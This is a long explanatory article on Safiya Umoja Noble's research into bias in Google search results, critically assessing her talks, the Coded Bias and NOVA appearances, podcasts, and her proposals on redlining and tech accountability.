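# Safiya Umoja Noble's talks, documentary appearances and interviews on algorithmic bias

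## Noble's study of search results and the argument she drew from it

Safiya Umoja Noble is an American internet scholar who studies algorithmic bias, the systematic tendency of an automated system to treat or portray some groups worse than others. She is best known for finding that, around 2010, a Google search for "black girls" brought up pornography. Before becoming a researcher, she spent over fifteen years in marketing and advertising, according to her author's note in The Root's *Google Equates Black Girls With Sex; Why?*. She took her doctorate in library and information science at the University of Illinois in 2012 with a dissertation, *Searching for black girls*, which she later developed into a book, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). She now holds an endowed chair at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she is professor of gender studies, African American studies and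 information studies, according to UCLA's profile, *Safiya U. Noble*. The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in 2021.

### How a results page comes about

Google answers queries from an index of the web, which it builds in advance using programs called crawlers that follow links from page to page. The search engine finds the pages in the index that match a query and ranks them. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, Google's founders, based their ranking method, PageRank, on the way scholars count citations. A page scores highly if many other pages link to it, and a link from a high-scoring page counts for more. The score is the chance that somebody clicking links at random would land on that page. Google combines PageRank with other signals, including what users click on, and said in 2013 that it used more than 200 factors in all. The pages ranked this way are the unpaid results, which are separate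 from the advertisements beside them.

In *A Society, Searching*, the first chapter of her book, Noble (2018) objects that the analogy between web pages and scholarship leaves out peer review. Web pages don't have to get past reviewers before anyone can cite them, as journal articles do.

Links and wording affect rank, so people design and promote web pages to rank higher in the unpaid results. This is called search engine optimisation, and it includes rewriting a page's text and code around likely search terms, reorganising the site, and getting other sites to link to it. Consultants outside Google sell this as a service. Companies with many websites have an advantage because their sites can link to one another. In *What Search Engines Say About Women*, an article for the feminist magazine Bitch, Noble (2012) gave this as one reason why a search for "women's magazines" returned Cosmopolitan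 and other titles from the publisher Hearst. She stopped looking on page 11 of the results without having found Bitch. Pranksters also use links to influence results, and one linking campaign tied the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush.

Advertisements were placed through a separate system, AdWords, which was Google's advertising product at the time. An advertiser chose keywords, set a daily spending limit and paid only when somebody clicked. Anyone could buy the keyword "black girls". Google did not block explicit content from AdWords until 2014, according to an extract from Noble's book in Time.

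Autosuggest offers completions while a user is still typing in a search box, based on what earlier users typed. In June 2012, Google settled a claim brought by a French anti-racism organisation over suggestions that attached the word "Jew" to people's names.

### The "black girls" search

Noble combined the racial and ethnic categories of the US census with gender categories and ran "dozens and dozens of searches", as she recalled in *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), a Social Science Bites podcast interview. She looked only at the first page of results because most people never go past it.

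Noble most closely analysed a screenshot of search results for "black girls" from 18 September 2011. A pornography site came first. By Noble's published count, five of the ten unpaid results were sexualised or pornographic, and three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls. One result belonged to Black Girls, a British rock band made up of white men. Noble wrote in The Root that the nonprofit Black Girls Rock! was the only organisation on the page devoted to encouraging Black girls. She classed every advertisement on the page as pornographic or hypersexual.

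Other descriptions are less precise. In the book chapter, Noble writes that a search she ran in spring 2011 returned a page "filled with porn", but she gives no count. A screenshot supports the count of half the unpaid results and all of the ads. The MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble*, a summary of her work, uses the phrase "mostly pornographic and hypersexualized content", which is fair if it means the whole page.

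Most of Noble's work was close reading, a method from the humanities, rather than counting. She clicked through to the top unpaid result and the top advertisement, examined the wording of the listings, and compared all this with older portrayals of Black women. The most relevant is the "Jezebel", a stereotype of Black women as sexually insatiable that was used in the slavery era to excuse rape. Noble argues that close reading was needed because numbers alone would not explain the results.

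She also had students run the search in class. They tended to assume they had made a mistake, so they put quotation marks around the words and checked that the computer wasn't logged in to Gmail, in case somebody's past searches were to blame. A pornography site still came top. The check was informal but useful, since Google does adjust results to the user. In the Bitch article, Noble warned readers that location, search history and pornography filters could all change the results they saw. She later played this down on the Social Science Bites podcast, saying that, according to research by Matthew Fuller and colleagues, people mostly get the same results in a different order.

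Noble (2013) explains in *Google search*, a note on her own site, that the wider project also covered Latinas, Asian women and girls, and white women. On the podcast she described the results for Black, Latina and Asian girls as "almost exclusively" pornographic or sexual, which is stronger than her own count for the one page above. In the Time extract, white girls are also among the groups whose 2013 results she found sexualised, commercialised or presented as curiosities, so the racial difference is one of degree. In The Root she called the results "consistently worse" for Black, Latina and Asian women, but gave no figures for the size of the gap.

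### Which year was it?

Accounts of the first search disagree, and some of the disagreement is Noble's own. The book chapter and the Time extract together give the fullest chronology:

- **2009:** André Brock, a friend and fellow academic, tells Noble she should see what happens when she Googles "black girls". She does, and takes the result for an aberration.
- **2010:** She begins a pilot study.
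- **Spring 2011:** Looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, she searches again and gets a page of pornography, with the children a few feet away.
- **18 September 2011:** She captures the page at the centre of the study.
- **2012:** Bitch publishes her article in the spring, Google's results change, and she completes the dissertation.

Accounts differ on the date of the family story. Writing in The Root around the start of 2013, Noble dated it to 2010 and said she had been helping the girls with schoolwork. *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal* (Howard, 2018), a profile for the news site Colorlines, also gives 2010. Accounts that start the story in 2011 are probably referring to the second search or the study itself, and 2012 is the year she published. The safest reading is that the first search was in 2009 and the study in 2011,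 though the finding doesn't depend on these dates.

The date when Google changed its results is also unclear. A note dated 15 April 2012 on a scanned copy of the Bitch article thanks Google for having already made the change. In the Time extract, Noble puts the change about five months after the article came out, which would be late summer. There may have been more than one change. When she wrote for The Root, the top result was no longer a pornography site, but it still relied on stereotypes of Black women. Searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualised material.

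### Why Noble thinks it happened

Noble does not set her explanation out as a formal argument, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Advertising pays for commercial search, so the search company's customers are the advertisers. The people typing queries are not.
2. Money and skill can put a page in front of searchers, through advertisements or through search engine optimisation.
3. The pornography industry has far more of both to spend on the words "black girls" than Black girls have.
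4. Users trust the first page and seldom look beyond it.
5. An old racist and sexist stereotype therefore reaches them looking like a neutral fact.

Few people dispute that advertising pays for search. Noble's strongest support for her argument that this skews results comes from Google's founders, Brin and Page, who wrote as graduate students that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers".

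The claim about buying rank is shakier because it conflates two kinds of payment. Advertisers pay Google, while site owners who want a better unpaid position pay consultants, whom Google often works against. In The Root, Noble kept the two apart, explaining that AdWords runs on a different algorithm from the one that ranks pages, but her later statements blur them. In the book, she holds that the advertising algorithm influences the unpaid results, and in an interview with Colorlines, *How Google Search Can Serve Up Racist Results*, she said that search engines make their money by prioritising whoever pays most to optimise their content. Her main evidence is a 2010 report by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which she cites both for Google's habit of placing its own services, such as YouTube and Google Maps, above their rivals and for the claim that sites which buy advertising move up.

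A screenshot can't show why the pornography site came first. Its owner may have advertised or hired a good search optimiser, the site may have had many links and clicks, or it may have been what most searchers wanted, which is the usual objection to her account. All of these would produce the same page, and nobody outside Google could inspect the ranking code. Noble replies on Social Science Bites that she cares about outcomes and isn't really interested in what the programmers intended. That is a reasonable defence of calling the results harmful, but it gives less support to the claim that profit explains them, which needs a mechanism. Her argument can rely on optimisation alone, but then Google gains only indirectly from the top unpaid result. The advertisements down the side support the claim more directly, because Google charged for clicks on them.

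The chapter relies on Pew Research Center surveys for its discussion of trust. Noble reports that 73 percent of search engine users said most or all of what they find is accurate and trustworthy, and that 62 percent did not know the difference between paid and unpaid results. These figures concern search in general, so they don't show that anyone came to believe something new about Black girls from the results page for "black girls". A close reading of a results page can't show this either, because the only reader it involves is the researcher.

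The closest thing to a test in the chapter is a 2013 study in which Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson manipulated the order of search results about political candidates. Voting preferences shifted substantially, and three quarters of the participants did not notice the manipulation. Ranking can therefore change people's minds, but that it does so for racial stereotypes is an inference. It is a plausible one, and Noble supports it with older research on stereotypes in the mass media.

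Noble also gives a cause somewhat separate from money. Google employed very few Black women, and engineering degrees teach almost nothing about the history of racial stereotypes, so the people testing the product were unlikely to think of checking for them. This seems plausible, and it would explain how such a result lasted for years even if nobody at Google had a reason to want it.

### What the evidence can carry

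Noble has been fairly open about how narrow her published evidence is. She ran dozens of searches, but the book rests on what she calls "only a handful of illustrative searches", chosen to make a point. Readers can't tell from them how often searches on identity went wrong, or how Google compared with other search engines. The study is almost entirely about Google because it was the largest.

The results also changed over time. Noble wrote that her chapter captured the years from 2009 to 2015 and would be history by the time anybody read it. She kept searching for "black girls" at least once a month and reported the improvement herself. But Google does not let outsiders query its index as it stood in September 2011, so they cannot check whether a different computer or day would have given different results, and the screenshots serve as the record.

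The blurb for Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* was less careful. It invited readers to search Google for "black girls" and told them, in the present tense, that "Big Booty" and other sexually explicit terms were likely to come up. In early February 2018, about a fortnight before publication, an official account of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) said that the results did not match the blurb. After a row on Twitter, Alexander Magoun, the IEEE's outreach historian, admitted that he had not read the book and apologised.

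He may well have been right about Google in 2018, but his criticism of the book was mistaken, because Noble says in it that the results had changed. Still, the blurb had suggested this test more than five years after Google removed the result. In the Time extract, Noble describes people in her audiences running the same test on their phones while she speaks. Some days the results horrify them, and on other days they are less concerned.

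## The early talks, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 a Harvard researcher reported that searching Google for names more common among African Americans brought up significantly more advertisements for criminal record checks. Headline writers asked whether Google was racist. The news bureau of the University of Illinois, where Noble then taught, interviewed her about it. In *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, Chamberlain put to her the usual objection that the results may simply reflect searchers' interests, whether or not anyone likes them.

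### Is a results page a mirror?

Noble told Chamberlain that search engines do retrieve popular sites, but also sites whose owners have spent money and skill on search engine optimisation. She said the advertisements beside the results for "black girls" were pornographic. Many people couldn't tell those advertisements from unpaid results, and most didn't look beyond the first two pages.

This shows that popularity isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be most of it, because companies spend money where there is demand. Google charged by the click, so a pornography company would keep buying the words "black girls" only if enough of the people typing them clicked on its advertisement. Likewise, it would keep paying a consultant to push its site up the unpaid results only if enough searchers visited the site. This spending probably made the results overstate what searchers wanted, but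 nobody outside Google could say by how much.

One of Noble's own examples suggests that popularity can raise a site's search ranking. In her 2012 Bitch article, she reported that Black Girls Rock! had ranked high on the first page while it was promoting a television special, and she attributed this to the number of people visiting its site. Her point was that few organisations can get on television, but the site still rose because people wanted to see it.

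Noble made better replies elsewhere. In the first chapter of *Algorithms of Oppression*, she points out that nobody had to type "porn" to get it. This doesn't refute the objection, since a search engine that learns from clicks could have learned the association from earlier users, but it does show the problem with relying on popularity. Men looking for pornography and girls looking for results about themselves typed the same two words, and the ranking gave the men what they wanted. Even if the results reflected users' interests perfectly, they would show Black girls what other people want from them. Noble also asks how a minority could ever change the way it appears if the majority decides.

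The chapter opens with a campaign from October 2013, in which the advertising agency Memac Ogilvy & Mather Dubai, working for the United Nations, laid real Google autosuggestions over pictures of women's mouths. One of them was that women should "be slaves". The campaign treated the suggestions as reflecting the people searching. Noble thought it was important but objected that it blamed those people and ignored the search engine's role.

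Google sometimes intervened in its results. It filtered out neo-Nazi sites in France and Germany, where the law required it, and changed the results for "black girls" in 2012. But when people complained about antisemitic results for "Jew", the company suggested searching for "Jewish people" instead and said it could do nothing about white supremacists taking over the word. A company that can change its results bears some responsibility for what it leaves up, whatever its users want. Noble therefore has the stronger argument about blame, but her reply in the Illinois interview leaves most of the objection about cause unanswered.

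### The TEDx talk

Noble spoke to a general audience at TEDxUIUC, an independently organised TED-style event at the University of Illinois. The video of *How biased are our algorithms?* (2014) went up on YouTube on 18 April 2014 and runs for just under 17 minutes. According to the video's description, Noble argues that search results reveal bias and that people should be sceptical of the algorithms they rely on every day.

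*How Safiya Umoja Noble Exposes Biases in Tech Platforms* (Claus, 2021), an article for the website InclusionHub, gives a fuller account of the talk. Noble told the audience about her 2009 search for "black girls" and how much it had disturbed her. She called search engines "amazing tools" but said that people don't see the ethical dilemmas, the biases or the ways money influences the results. Then she asked the audience to picture an "imagine-engine" on which users choose their biases. Anyone who wanted racism or sexism would tick a box for it, and nobody else would get it by default. Claus also describes an image search for "beautiful" and the story behind the *Bitch* article, but doesn't say whether Noble discussed either in the talk.

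For pornography, this request is fairly modest, because users could already turn on filters to screen it out and Noble was in effect asking for the filters to be on by default. It also fits her *Bitch* article, in which she did not object to people typing "porn" and getting porn.

Racism is harder to filter with a tick-box, because somebody first has to decide which pages count as racist. A search company would then be making far more judgements of a kind Noble already doesn't trust it to make. She would presumably answer that the boxes at least let users see that a choice exists.

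### The 2016 talk and the Bitch story

Noble's next widely used talk was shorter, at 12 minutes, and had many more examples. In *Personal Democracy Forum at NYU*, a note on her site, Noble recalls speaking at that forum one summer and previewing her forthcoming book. *Challenging the Algorithms of Oppression*, an entry in an online toolkit from Northeastern University Library, summarises a talk of that title in which she discusses searches for "girls" and "Black girls" and the role of advertising algorithms.

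The words come from Coconote's *Search Engines and Social Representation Issues*, a machine-made transcript without the event's name or year. In it Noble says that she is finishing the book "this summer" and that the June 2015 murders at a Black church in South Carolina happened "last summer". That dates it to 2016, and it is almost certainly the same talk. The transcript has some obvious mishearings, so its wording may not be exact.

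Noble began with the search results for "black girls" and then explained how she got an article about them published. She first wanted to write for Essence, a magazine for Black women, but said it had no interest in writers who weren't already well known. Then she tried Bitch, where the editors told her that everybody knows a search for girls brings up pornography, and that this was not a story. They argued by email until Noble told them to search for "women's magazines" and see whether Bitch appeared in the first five pages of results. It didn't, and they assigned her the article.

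In Claus's account, Noble searched for "feminist magazine" instead. This is probably a mistake, because Noble's complaint was that only people who already had feminism in mind could find *Bitch*. In the printed article, she gave up on page 11 of the search results, which fits a challenge about the first five pages.

The pitch was clever because it showed the editors how the problem was hurting their magazine. But the example is weaker evidence of bias than the "black girls" page, because Cosmopolitan had far more readers than Bitch, and a ranking based purely on popularity would have looked much the same.

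### "Beautiful", and whether results depend on the user

Noble then showed an image search for "beautiful". She hadn't typed "women" and had expected a beach or a landscape, but the results followed what she called a white beauty norm. The screenshot in her book dates from December 2014, some months after the TEDx video. Cosmetics companies may have had a commercial interest in the word, but a simpler explanation is that people attach it to pictures of women more often than to pictures of beaches, and mostly to white women. If so, the example would be better evidence of bias in what people publish than of the influence of advertising.

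In the talk, Noble also answered people who tell her that her search results reflect who she is. She said that her research team tries to remove its digital traces from the computers it uses, and that Google had never tailored anything to her based on her years of writing about race. She also said that "plenty of studies" had found personalisation weaker than people suppose, though she didn't name any. The strength of personalisation matters for her whole method, because if results varied greatly between people, a screenshot would show only what one researcher saw.

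The best measurements from the period support her. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) used data collected in late 2012 and early 2013. Two hundred people each ran 80 searches while logged in to their own Google accounts. For every search, the researchers ran the same query at the same time from two new accounts with almost no history. They used two because Google sometimes gives different results even to identical users. After allowing for that, they attributed differences in 11.7 percent of results to personalisation, and the top of the page varied less than the bottom.

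They also built artificial accounts to find out what caused the differences. Some of these visited websites popular with Black, white, Asian or Hispanic Americans every day for a month and then ran 120 test searches. Neither the browsing nor the gender on an account's profile made a measurable difference; only location and being logged in did. An account with a Black woman's browsing history would therefore probably have received much the same page as anybody else's, which is what Noble said had happened to her. But the test searches were popular queries on subjects such as news, gadgets and health, with no category for identity.

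When someone demonstrates searches live, as Noble did with her students, one search can also affect the results of the next. When Hannák and colleagues ran two searches less than ten minutes apart, the first changed about three of the ten results for the second.

Other measurements are less favourable to her. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) reports an earlier comparison in which, on average, only 53 percent of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. But the researchers removed personalisation with Startpage and Tor, which hide the user's location as well as their identity, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in location.

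Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, used automated browsers to search from Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Half their queries concerned the Israel-Palestine conflict and the rest concerned everyday matters, such as how to tie a tie. Results varied more than earlier researchers had found, and more for the conflict than for everyday matters. Browsing history also made a significant difference on Google, although the company claims to limit its use. When Google's rival DuckDuckGo published a critical study in 2018, Google's search liaison, Danny Sullivan, replied that Google personalised results very little and that they differed because of location, language, platform and time (Search Engine Land, *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*).

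Noble was right about personalisation on the evidence available in 2016. But search engines change, and if results now vary most for contested subjects, race may be one of them.

### Advertising or information retrieval?

Noble also told the audience that search engines run on advertising algorithms, not information retrieval algorithms. She repeats this in the book: "Google creates advertising algorithms, not information algorithms."

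Taken literally, this claim is false, because finding and ranking relevant pages is information retrieval. Noble herself says that Google's founders, Brin and Page, aimed to deliver the ten or so most relevant documents. Her chapter also wrongly describes AdWords as an essential part of how PageRank orders advertisements, when PageRank only scores web pages.

She seems to mean something narrower and more defensible. In the talk she says that search companies don't care about retrieval in the way that librarians do. A librarian has no advertisers to please and can ask readers what they are after. As students, Brin and Page warned about advertising and gave an example from their own search engine. It had returned a page that, they wrote, a search engine that took money for mobile phone advertisements would have difficulty justifying to its advertisers. That is a good reason to expect bias in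 commercial search, but it isn't a measurement of that bias.

Two of her other examples add little support. One was autosuggest for Trayvon Martin, the Black teenager shot dead in Florida in 2012, and for George Zimmerman, who shot him. Noble had written about this for the journal The Black Scholar, and she said the suggestions characterised the reputations of both. She added that clicking on a suggestion takes people to popular pages, which "might be linked to advertisers". The link to advertisers is a guess, and autosuggest is a poor example to use for it because it reflects users more closely than anything else Google shows.

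The other example was YouTube's results for Mike Brown, whom a police officer shot dead in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. His shooting came up first. Noble said that if somebody murdered her son, she would not want his death to be the story that dominated the internet, and that YouTube and CNN were profiting from sending people to it. They probably were, but few people outside Brown's community had heard of him before he died, and a librarian would probably have started with the shooting too. Changing how search makes money would therefore do little to change which story came first.

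### Dylann Roof's search

Noble's most serious example was Dylann Roof, the white supremacist who murdered nine African Americans in a South Carolina church. In an online manifesto, Roof wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and had "never been the same since that day". The first website he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens. Noble called the group "the businessman's KKK" and said it passed its website off as a conservative news site. She credited *Cyber Racism*, by the sociologist Jessie Daniels, with exposing this tactic. Roof kept searching, read about what he called the Jewish problem, and declared himself completely racially aware.

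Most of Noble's examples show a results page and leave the audience to infer its effect on readers. Here a reader describes the effect himself, which makes this the best evidence in the talk that search results can do harm. It is still one man's account of his own conversion, written to justify himself. By that account, he was already reading about race on Wikipedia when he chose the search phrase, so his conversion may already have been well under way. Noble also treats the first site he came to as the top result, though Google may not have listed it first. Nothing in his account suggests that the Council paid for its position, so the example supports her worry about unvetted information better than her claims about advertising.

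She then went too far in her reply to Roof. She said there is "actually not a phenomenon called black-on-white crime" and that FBI statistics disprove it because the majority of homicides happen within one group. Most murdered white Americans are indeed killed by white people, and most murdered Black Americans by Black people. But the FBI's homicide tables also include white victims of Black offenders and Black victims of white ones, and homicide figures can't establish the pattern for other crimes, such as robbery or assault.

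A reasonable version of Noble's point is that most killings happen within racial groups, which is a good answer to white supremacists who use the phrase "black on white crime" to suggest a racial campaign against white people. Noble instead told the audience to take away the phrase "white-on-white crime", as a riposte to talk of "black on black crime". She also made a more useful criticism, that the FBI figures don't appear on the first page of results for Roof's query. Somebody who types a loaded phrase needs the statistics and some context near the top, and by Roof's account he got propaganda.

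Noble ended by discussing library closures and university provosts who ask why they need a library when they have Google. She said the world has more data and technology than ever, along with more inequality and injustice. Both may be true, but she gave no evidence in the talk that one causes the other.

### Use in universities

University staff have shared both talks. Washington University in St. Louis included Noble's TEDx video in a 2020 guide to teaching for social impact. The University of Stuttgart has the video on its website, and American University lists it in *Software, Algorithms and AI*, a list of resources. Northeastern University Library chose the 2016 talk. This is decent evidence that teachers find the talks useful, but it doesn't show how many students watched them. The Washington and Stuttgart entries carry no view counts.

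Turnrose (2017) reported in *Politics of Search Engines* that Noble spoke to students at Saint Mary's College of California in January 2017. She showed them screenshots of pornographic search results for Black, Latina and Asian girls and urged them to reject the idea that technology is neutral. Turnrose wrote that she cited Pew research showing that 23 percent of Americans believe what Google says reflects reality. Her book gives Pew's figure for trust as 73 percent of search engine users, so either she misspoke or he misheard.

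## Films, broadcasts and podcasts, 2018 to 2021

Noble probably reached more people through Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* than through any of her talks, though the film is mostly about another researcher's work. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020, aired on the American public broadcaster PBS on 22 March 2021 and came to Netflix two weeks later.

### Noble's part in "Coded Bias"

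The film follows Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab who found that face-detection software could not detect her face. She then tested commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The filmmakers' *Educational Discussion Guide* (2020) for hosts of Coded Bias screenings gives 37 percent for the women, probably by mistake. A follow-up study of Amazon's software found error rates of 31 percent for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men.

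These figures are old, as are the products tested. The researchers' explanation was that as many as 80 percent of the people in the standard image sets were lighter-skinned, which made poor performance on everyone else easy to miss.

Noble had no part in these studies. According to Sloan Film Summit's *Case Studies Fri 4.8.2022* (2022), Kantayya started from a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and a talk by Buolamwini, then read Noble and other authors during her research. Apple TV's *Coded Bias* listing bills Noble third, after Buolamwini and O'Neil. But PBS's page for the film, *Coded Bias* (2020), tells Buolamwini's story and names Noble only in an alphabetical list of other experts, so her part in the film is almost certainly small.

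Shelby (2021), in *Documentary Review*, quotes Noble saying in the film that "the way we know about algorithmic impact is looking at the outcomes." Noble's own study uses this principle, but it works even better for Buolamwini's "Gender Shades", where each photograph came with a label and the researchers could count the mistakes. A search for "black girls" has no correct answer, so Noble had to argue that the results page was bad. That is easy when the page is full of pornography and harder for a search like "beautiful".

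Noble also helped promote the film. The International Documentary Association hosted an online conversation between her and Kantayya, billing Noble as a "film subject". On 20 April 2021 she joined a panel at the Computer History Museum, which had offered its audience a viewing of the film. She said there would be no "algorithmic fix" for racism, structural inequality or the wealth gap. She wanted technology companies to put historians, social scientists and specialists in gender and ethnic studies on their product teams, with as much power as the engineers.

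Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who had worked on the Amazon study, put more weight on the law. She told the same panel that companies had no incentive to change, and that regulators and courts should hold them accountable when they systematically harm particular groups. Raji's remedy looks more practical, because a company with no legal reason to give historians that much power probably won't. A ranking change did remove the pornography from the "black girls" page, though Noble is surely right that no ranking change will close the wealth gap.

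### Search on television and radio

Noble had a much larger role in "Search Engine Breakdown", a programme of just over 20 minutes from the PBS science series NOVA that premiered on 14 April 2021. PBS's *Search Engine Breakdown* (2021) describes it as the work of two researchers investigating their own discoveries. They were Noble and the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney, whose study of advertisements for criminal record checks had led to Noble's 2013 interview in Illinois.

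UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble Featured on PBS's NOVA* quotes Noble as saying that ranking carries authority because "we know very early what it means to be number one". She also explained that a search engine picks up signals from what people have clicked on and from "things that are popular". This explanation gives popularity a bigger role than her early talks did.

Later in 2021 she again emphasised money. In *The Hidden Biases of Search Engine Algorithms*, a WNYC Studios interview for the radio programme The Takeaway, she called Google an advertising platform that "really privileges the highest bidders". The explanation in NOVA is closer to how ranking works, because advertisers don't bid for unpaid results.

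Melissa Harris-Perry, who presented The Takeaway, asked whether the results might be an accurate picture of how society thinks of Black girls. Noble agreed that the stereotypes were centuries old, but said people could recognise a racist image in a Hollywood film as somebody's point of view, whereas they take a search engine for a "knowledge portal". This answers the objection that results mirror society better than the answer about money does, because it would hold even if the results reflected users perfectly. But she probably overstates how well film audiences recognised such images as a point of view, since her own account of the Jezebel stereotype depends on earlier generations having believed it.

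On NOVA she also described an algorithm as "in essence, a decision tree", in which certain conditions lead to a certain decision. This description fits some kinds of software better than others. In *Coded Bias*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci distinguishes programs that people write like a recipe from programs that learn from large amounts of data. The distinction matters for blame because an engineer can find the line of code that produced a bad result in a written program, but a learned association may not have such a line.

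On NOVA, Noble made one new and fairly modest suggestion, that search results could let people see the "disinformation farms" behind propaganda and perhaps who was paying for it. This might have helped with Dylann Roof's search, which turned up a white supremacist group's website passed off as conservative news. It would also leave the page up, so it raises fewer free expression problems than removal. Somebody would still have to identify the backers and keep track of them as they changed their names.

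In October 2020, Noble joined a conversation with Prince Harry and Meghan, who cited her book, for TIME100 Talks, an online series from Time magazine. She lists the series on her website alongside a voting advertisement for Levi's and many podcasts.

### "Got Science?" and technological redlining

"Got Science?" has one of the clearest podcast explanations of technological redlining, Noble's term for discrimination carried out through data and automated rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, released the episode, *It's Just Code. How Can It Be Biased?*, on 12 March 2019.

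Redlining takes its name from maps on which American officials in the 1930s coloured Black neighbourhoods red to mark them as bad risks for mortgages. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans against default, generally refused to do so in these neighbourhoods, and lenders avoided them. On the Union of Concerned Scientists podcast, Noble said that the insurance industry had long used postcodes to help determine who would get a mortgage. She conflates insurance with lending, but the mechanism is much the same in both.

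Suppose a car insurer's formula doesn't use race but charges drivers $1,500 a year in one postcode and $1,000 in another. Each postcode has a thousand drivers, all with identical records. If 800 drivers in the expensive postcode and 100 in the cheaper one are Black, then Black drivers pay $1,444 on average and everyone else pays $1,091.

The insurer would reply that claims are higher in the expensive postcode, perhaps because of theft or heavy traffic. That may well be true, and the price would then be accurate on average. But a careful driver there still pays for what happens to the neighbours, and segregation strongly influenced who lives where.

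Noble argues that companies can now do this with far more than a postcode. They can combine people's demographic details, search history and posts into a profile, then use it to decide who gets goods and services. Banning postcodes from the formula wouldn't help much, because the rest of the profile would often reveal the neighbourhood. People also can't see their profiles, so they have little chance of correcting them.

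She didn't give an example backed by measurements in the interview. The *Coded Bias* guide applies her term to insurance rates and credit card limits, and mentions lower limits on the Apple credit card, but gives no figures. The guide has a much better example, though it doesn't connect it to Noble. In 2019 researchers examined an algorithm that many American hospitals used to recommend patients for extra care. Its developers had left out race and used predicted spending as a stand-in for how ill each patient was. Black patients had historically spent less, partly because fewer had insurance, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. This measured effect is close to what Noble describes.

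Redlining is also a different kind of harm from the one in her search study. It denies a particular person something specific, such as a loan or a hospital appointment, while nobody lost either from seeing the "black girls" page. American law already covers some redlining. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said it could use the Fair Credit Reporting Act against companies whose algorithms deny people jobs, housing or credit, but no such law covers degrading search results.

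The examples about money in the same interview are weaker:

- **J.C. Penney:** Noble said that the department store came first for "dresses" because it was willing to pay, and she told the story straight after describing Google's advertising auctions. But the scandal, which The New York Times exposed in 2011, was about links that somebody had paid other websites to carry. Google punished the store by pushing it down the results.
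- **Starbucks:** She said that a search for the closest coffee shop would probably list Starbucks because it is a large advertiser. Starbucks also has a great many coffee shops. On The Takeaway she used a search for the nearest Starbucks as an example of Google getting things right, and argued that accuracy on dull questions leads people to trust it on contentious ones. That is the more interesting point.
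- **Black Girls Code:** By 2019 this nonprofit came first for "black girls", which Noble linked to Google's large financial investment in it. Perhaps, but its name also contains the search term.

When asked how to build a better search engine, Noble said she wasn't really interested in a technical solution and talked about libraries and public education. She described sending students into the library stacks to see which books were next to the one they wanted. One student found that books on LGBTQ communities were shelved near books on sexual deviance and criminality. Noble told this story to show that whoever organises knowledge has power over it. The story also shows that librarians, whose standards she prefers to Google's, have built prejudice into their own systems.

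### Who is accountable?

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) interviewed Noble in February 2021 on its podcast, At Liberty. In the blurb for the episode, *Google This* (2021), the ACLU asks listeners to imagine searching Google's images for "gorilla" and getting photos of a Black couple.

This looks like a garbled version of a real incident. In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. The app sorts people's own photographs, so the label appeared in a private album, not on a public results page. Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and stopped the app from using the label.

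The ACLU then asked whether such a result is just a glitch, or whether Google is an advertising company replicating the discrimination around it. Neither explanation fits the Google Photos case very well. No advertiser gained from the label, and the failure more closely resembles those Buolamwini measured, in which software performed worst on the people its makers had tested it on least.

Noble answers, in a line the ACLU quotes, that the logic of these platforms is racist and sexist because it "would allow for" false and misleading results of this kind. By that standard, a company is at fault for failing to prevent the result, whatever caused it. The standard is demanding for a search engine that handles billions of queries, many of them new, but it is reasonable for an obvious and foreseeable failure that a company could find by testing its product with Black users before release.

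She was more specific on The Takeaway about who should enforce this. She named the Federal Trade Commission, called for a digital office in the civil rights division of the Department of Justice, and said victims needed some recourse beyond suing. She also suggested using antitrust law to give the public more choice. More competition might help, but a rival that also relied on advertising and learned from the same users could easily produce the same search results.

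Noble said that over ten years she had watched Google push bad results down after critics or journalists embarrassed it, which supports the case for outside pressure. One example was a racist doctored image of Michelle Obama that came up first in an image search for her name. Google responded publicly in 2009, partly by placing a notice beside the results to explain that they can contain disturbing material, which the company doesn't endorse. Noble takes the later changes as proof that Google can act when it wants to. They are good evidence of that, though acting on one notorious image is much easier than finding similar images before they attract attention.

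### A clean-up fund

In October 2021 Noble told the public radio programme Marketplace that technology companies owed the public "restoration", and that there could be clean-up funds "the way Exxon or other pipeline companies have to pay for cleanup" (*Algorithms are often biased. What if tech firms were held responsible?*, 2021). The funds would pay for public education, legal fees for people trying to remove terrible information about themselves from the internet, and work towards new laws. She singled out voting because people had used the internet to disenfranchise poor, Black and Latino voters.

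Noble didn't say which companies would pay, or how much. The comparison with oil leaves two possibilities, since American law provides two ways to pay for spills. A company that spills oil is liable for cleaning it up. A national fund, financed by a tax on each barrel, can also pay when nobody knows who caused the spill or the responsible party can't pay.

Liability requires tracing the harm to a company. That is feasible for the hospital algorithm, which had one developer and patients whose records researchers could check. It may also be feasible for facial recognition. In 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match and held him for 30 hours, so both the victim and the mistake were identifiable.

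Harm from search is much harder to attribute and measure. A pornography company, perhaps a consultant, Google's ranking and the people who clicked all contributed to the harm from the "black girls" page. Nobody knows how many girls saw it or how it affected them. An oil company can't usually claim that somebody else made the oil, but section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act largely protects websites from liability for what other people publish.

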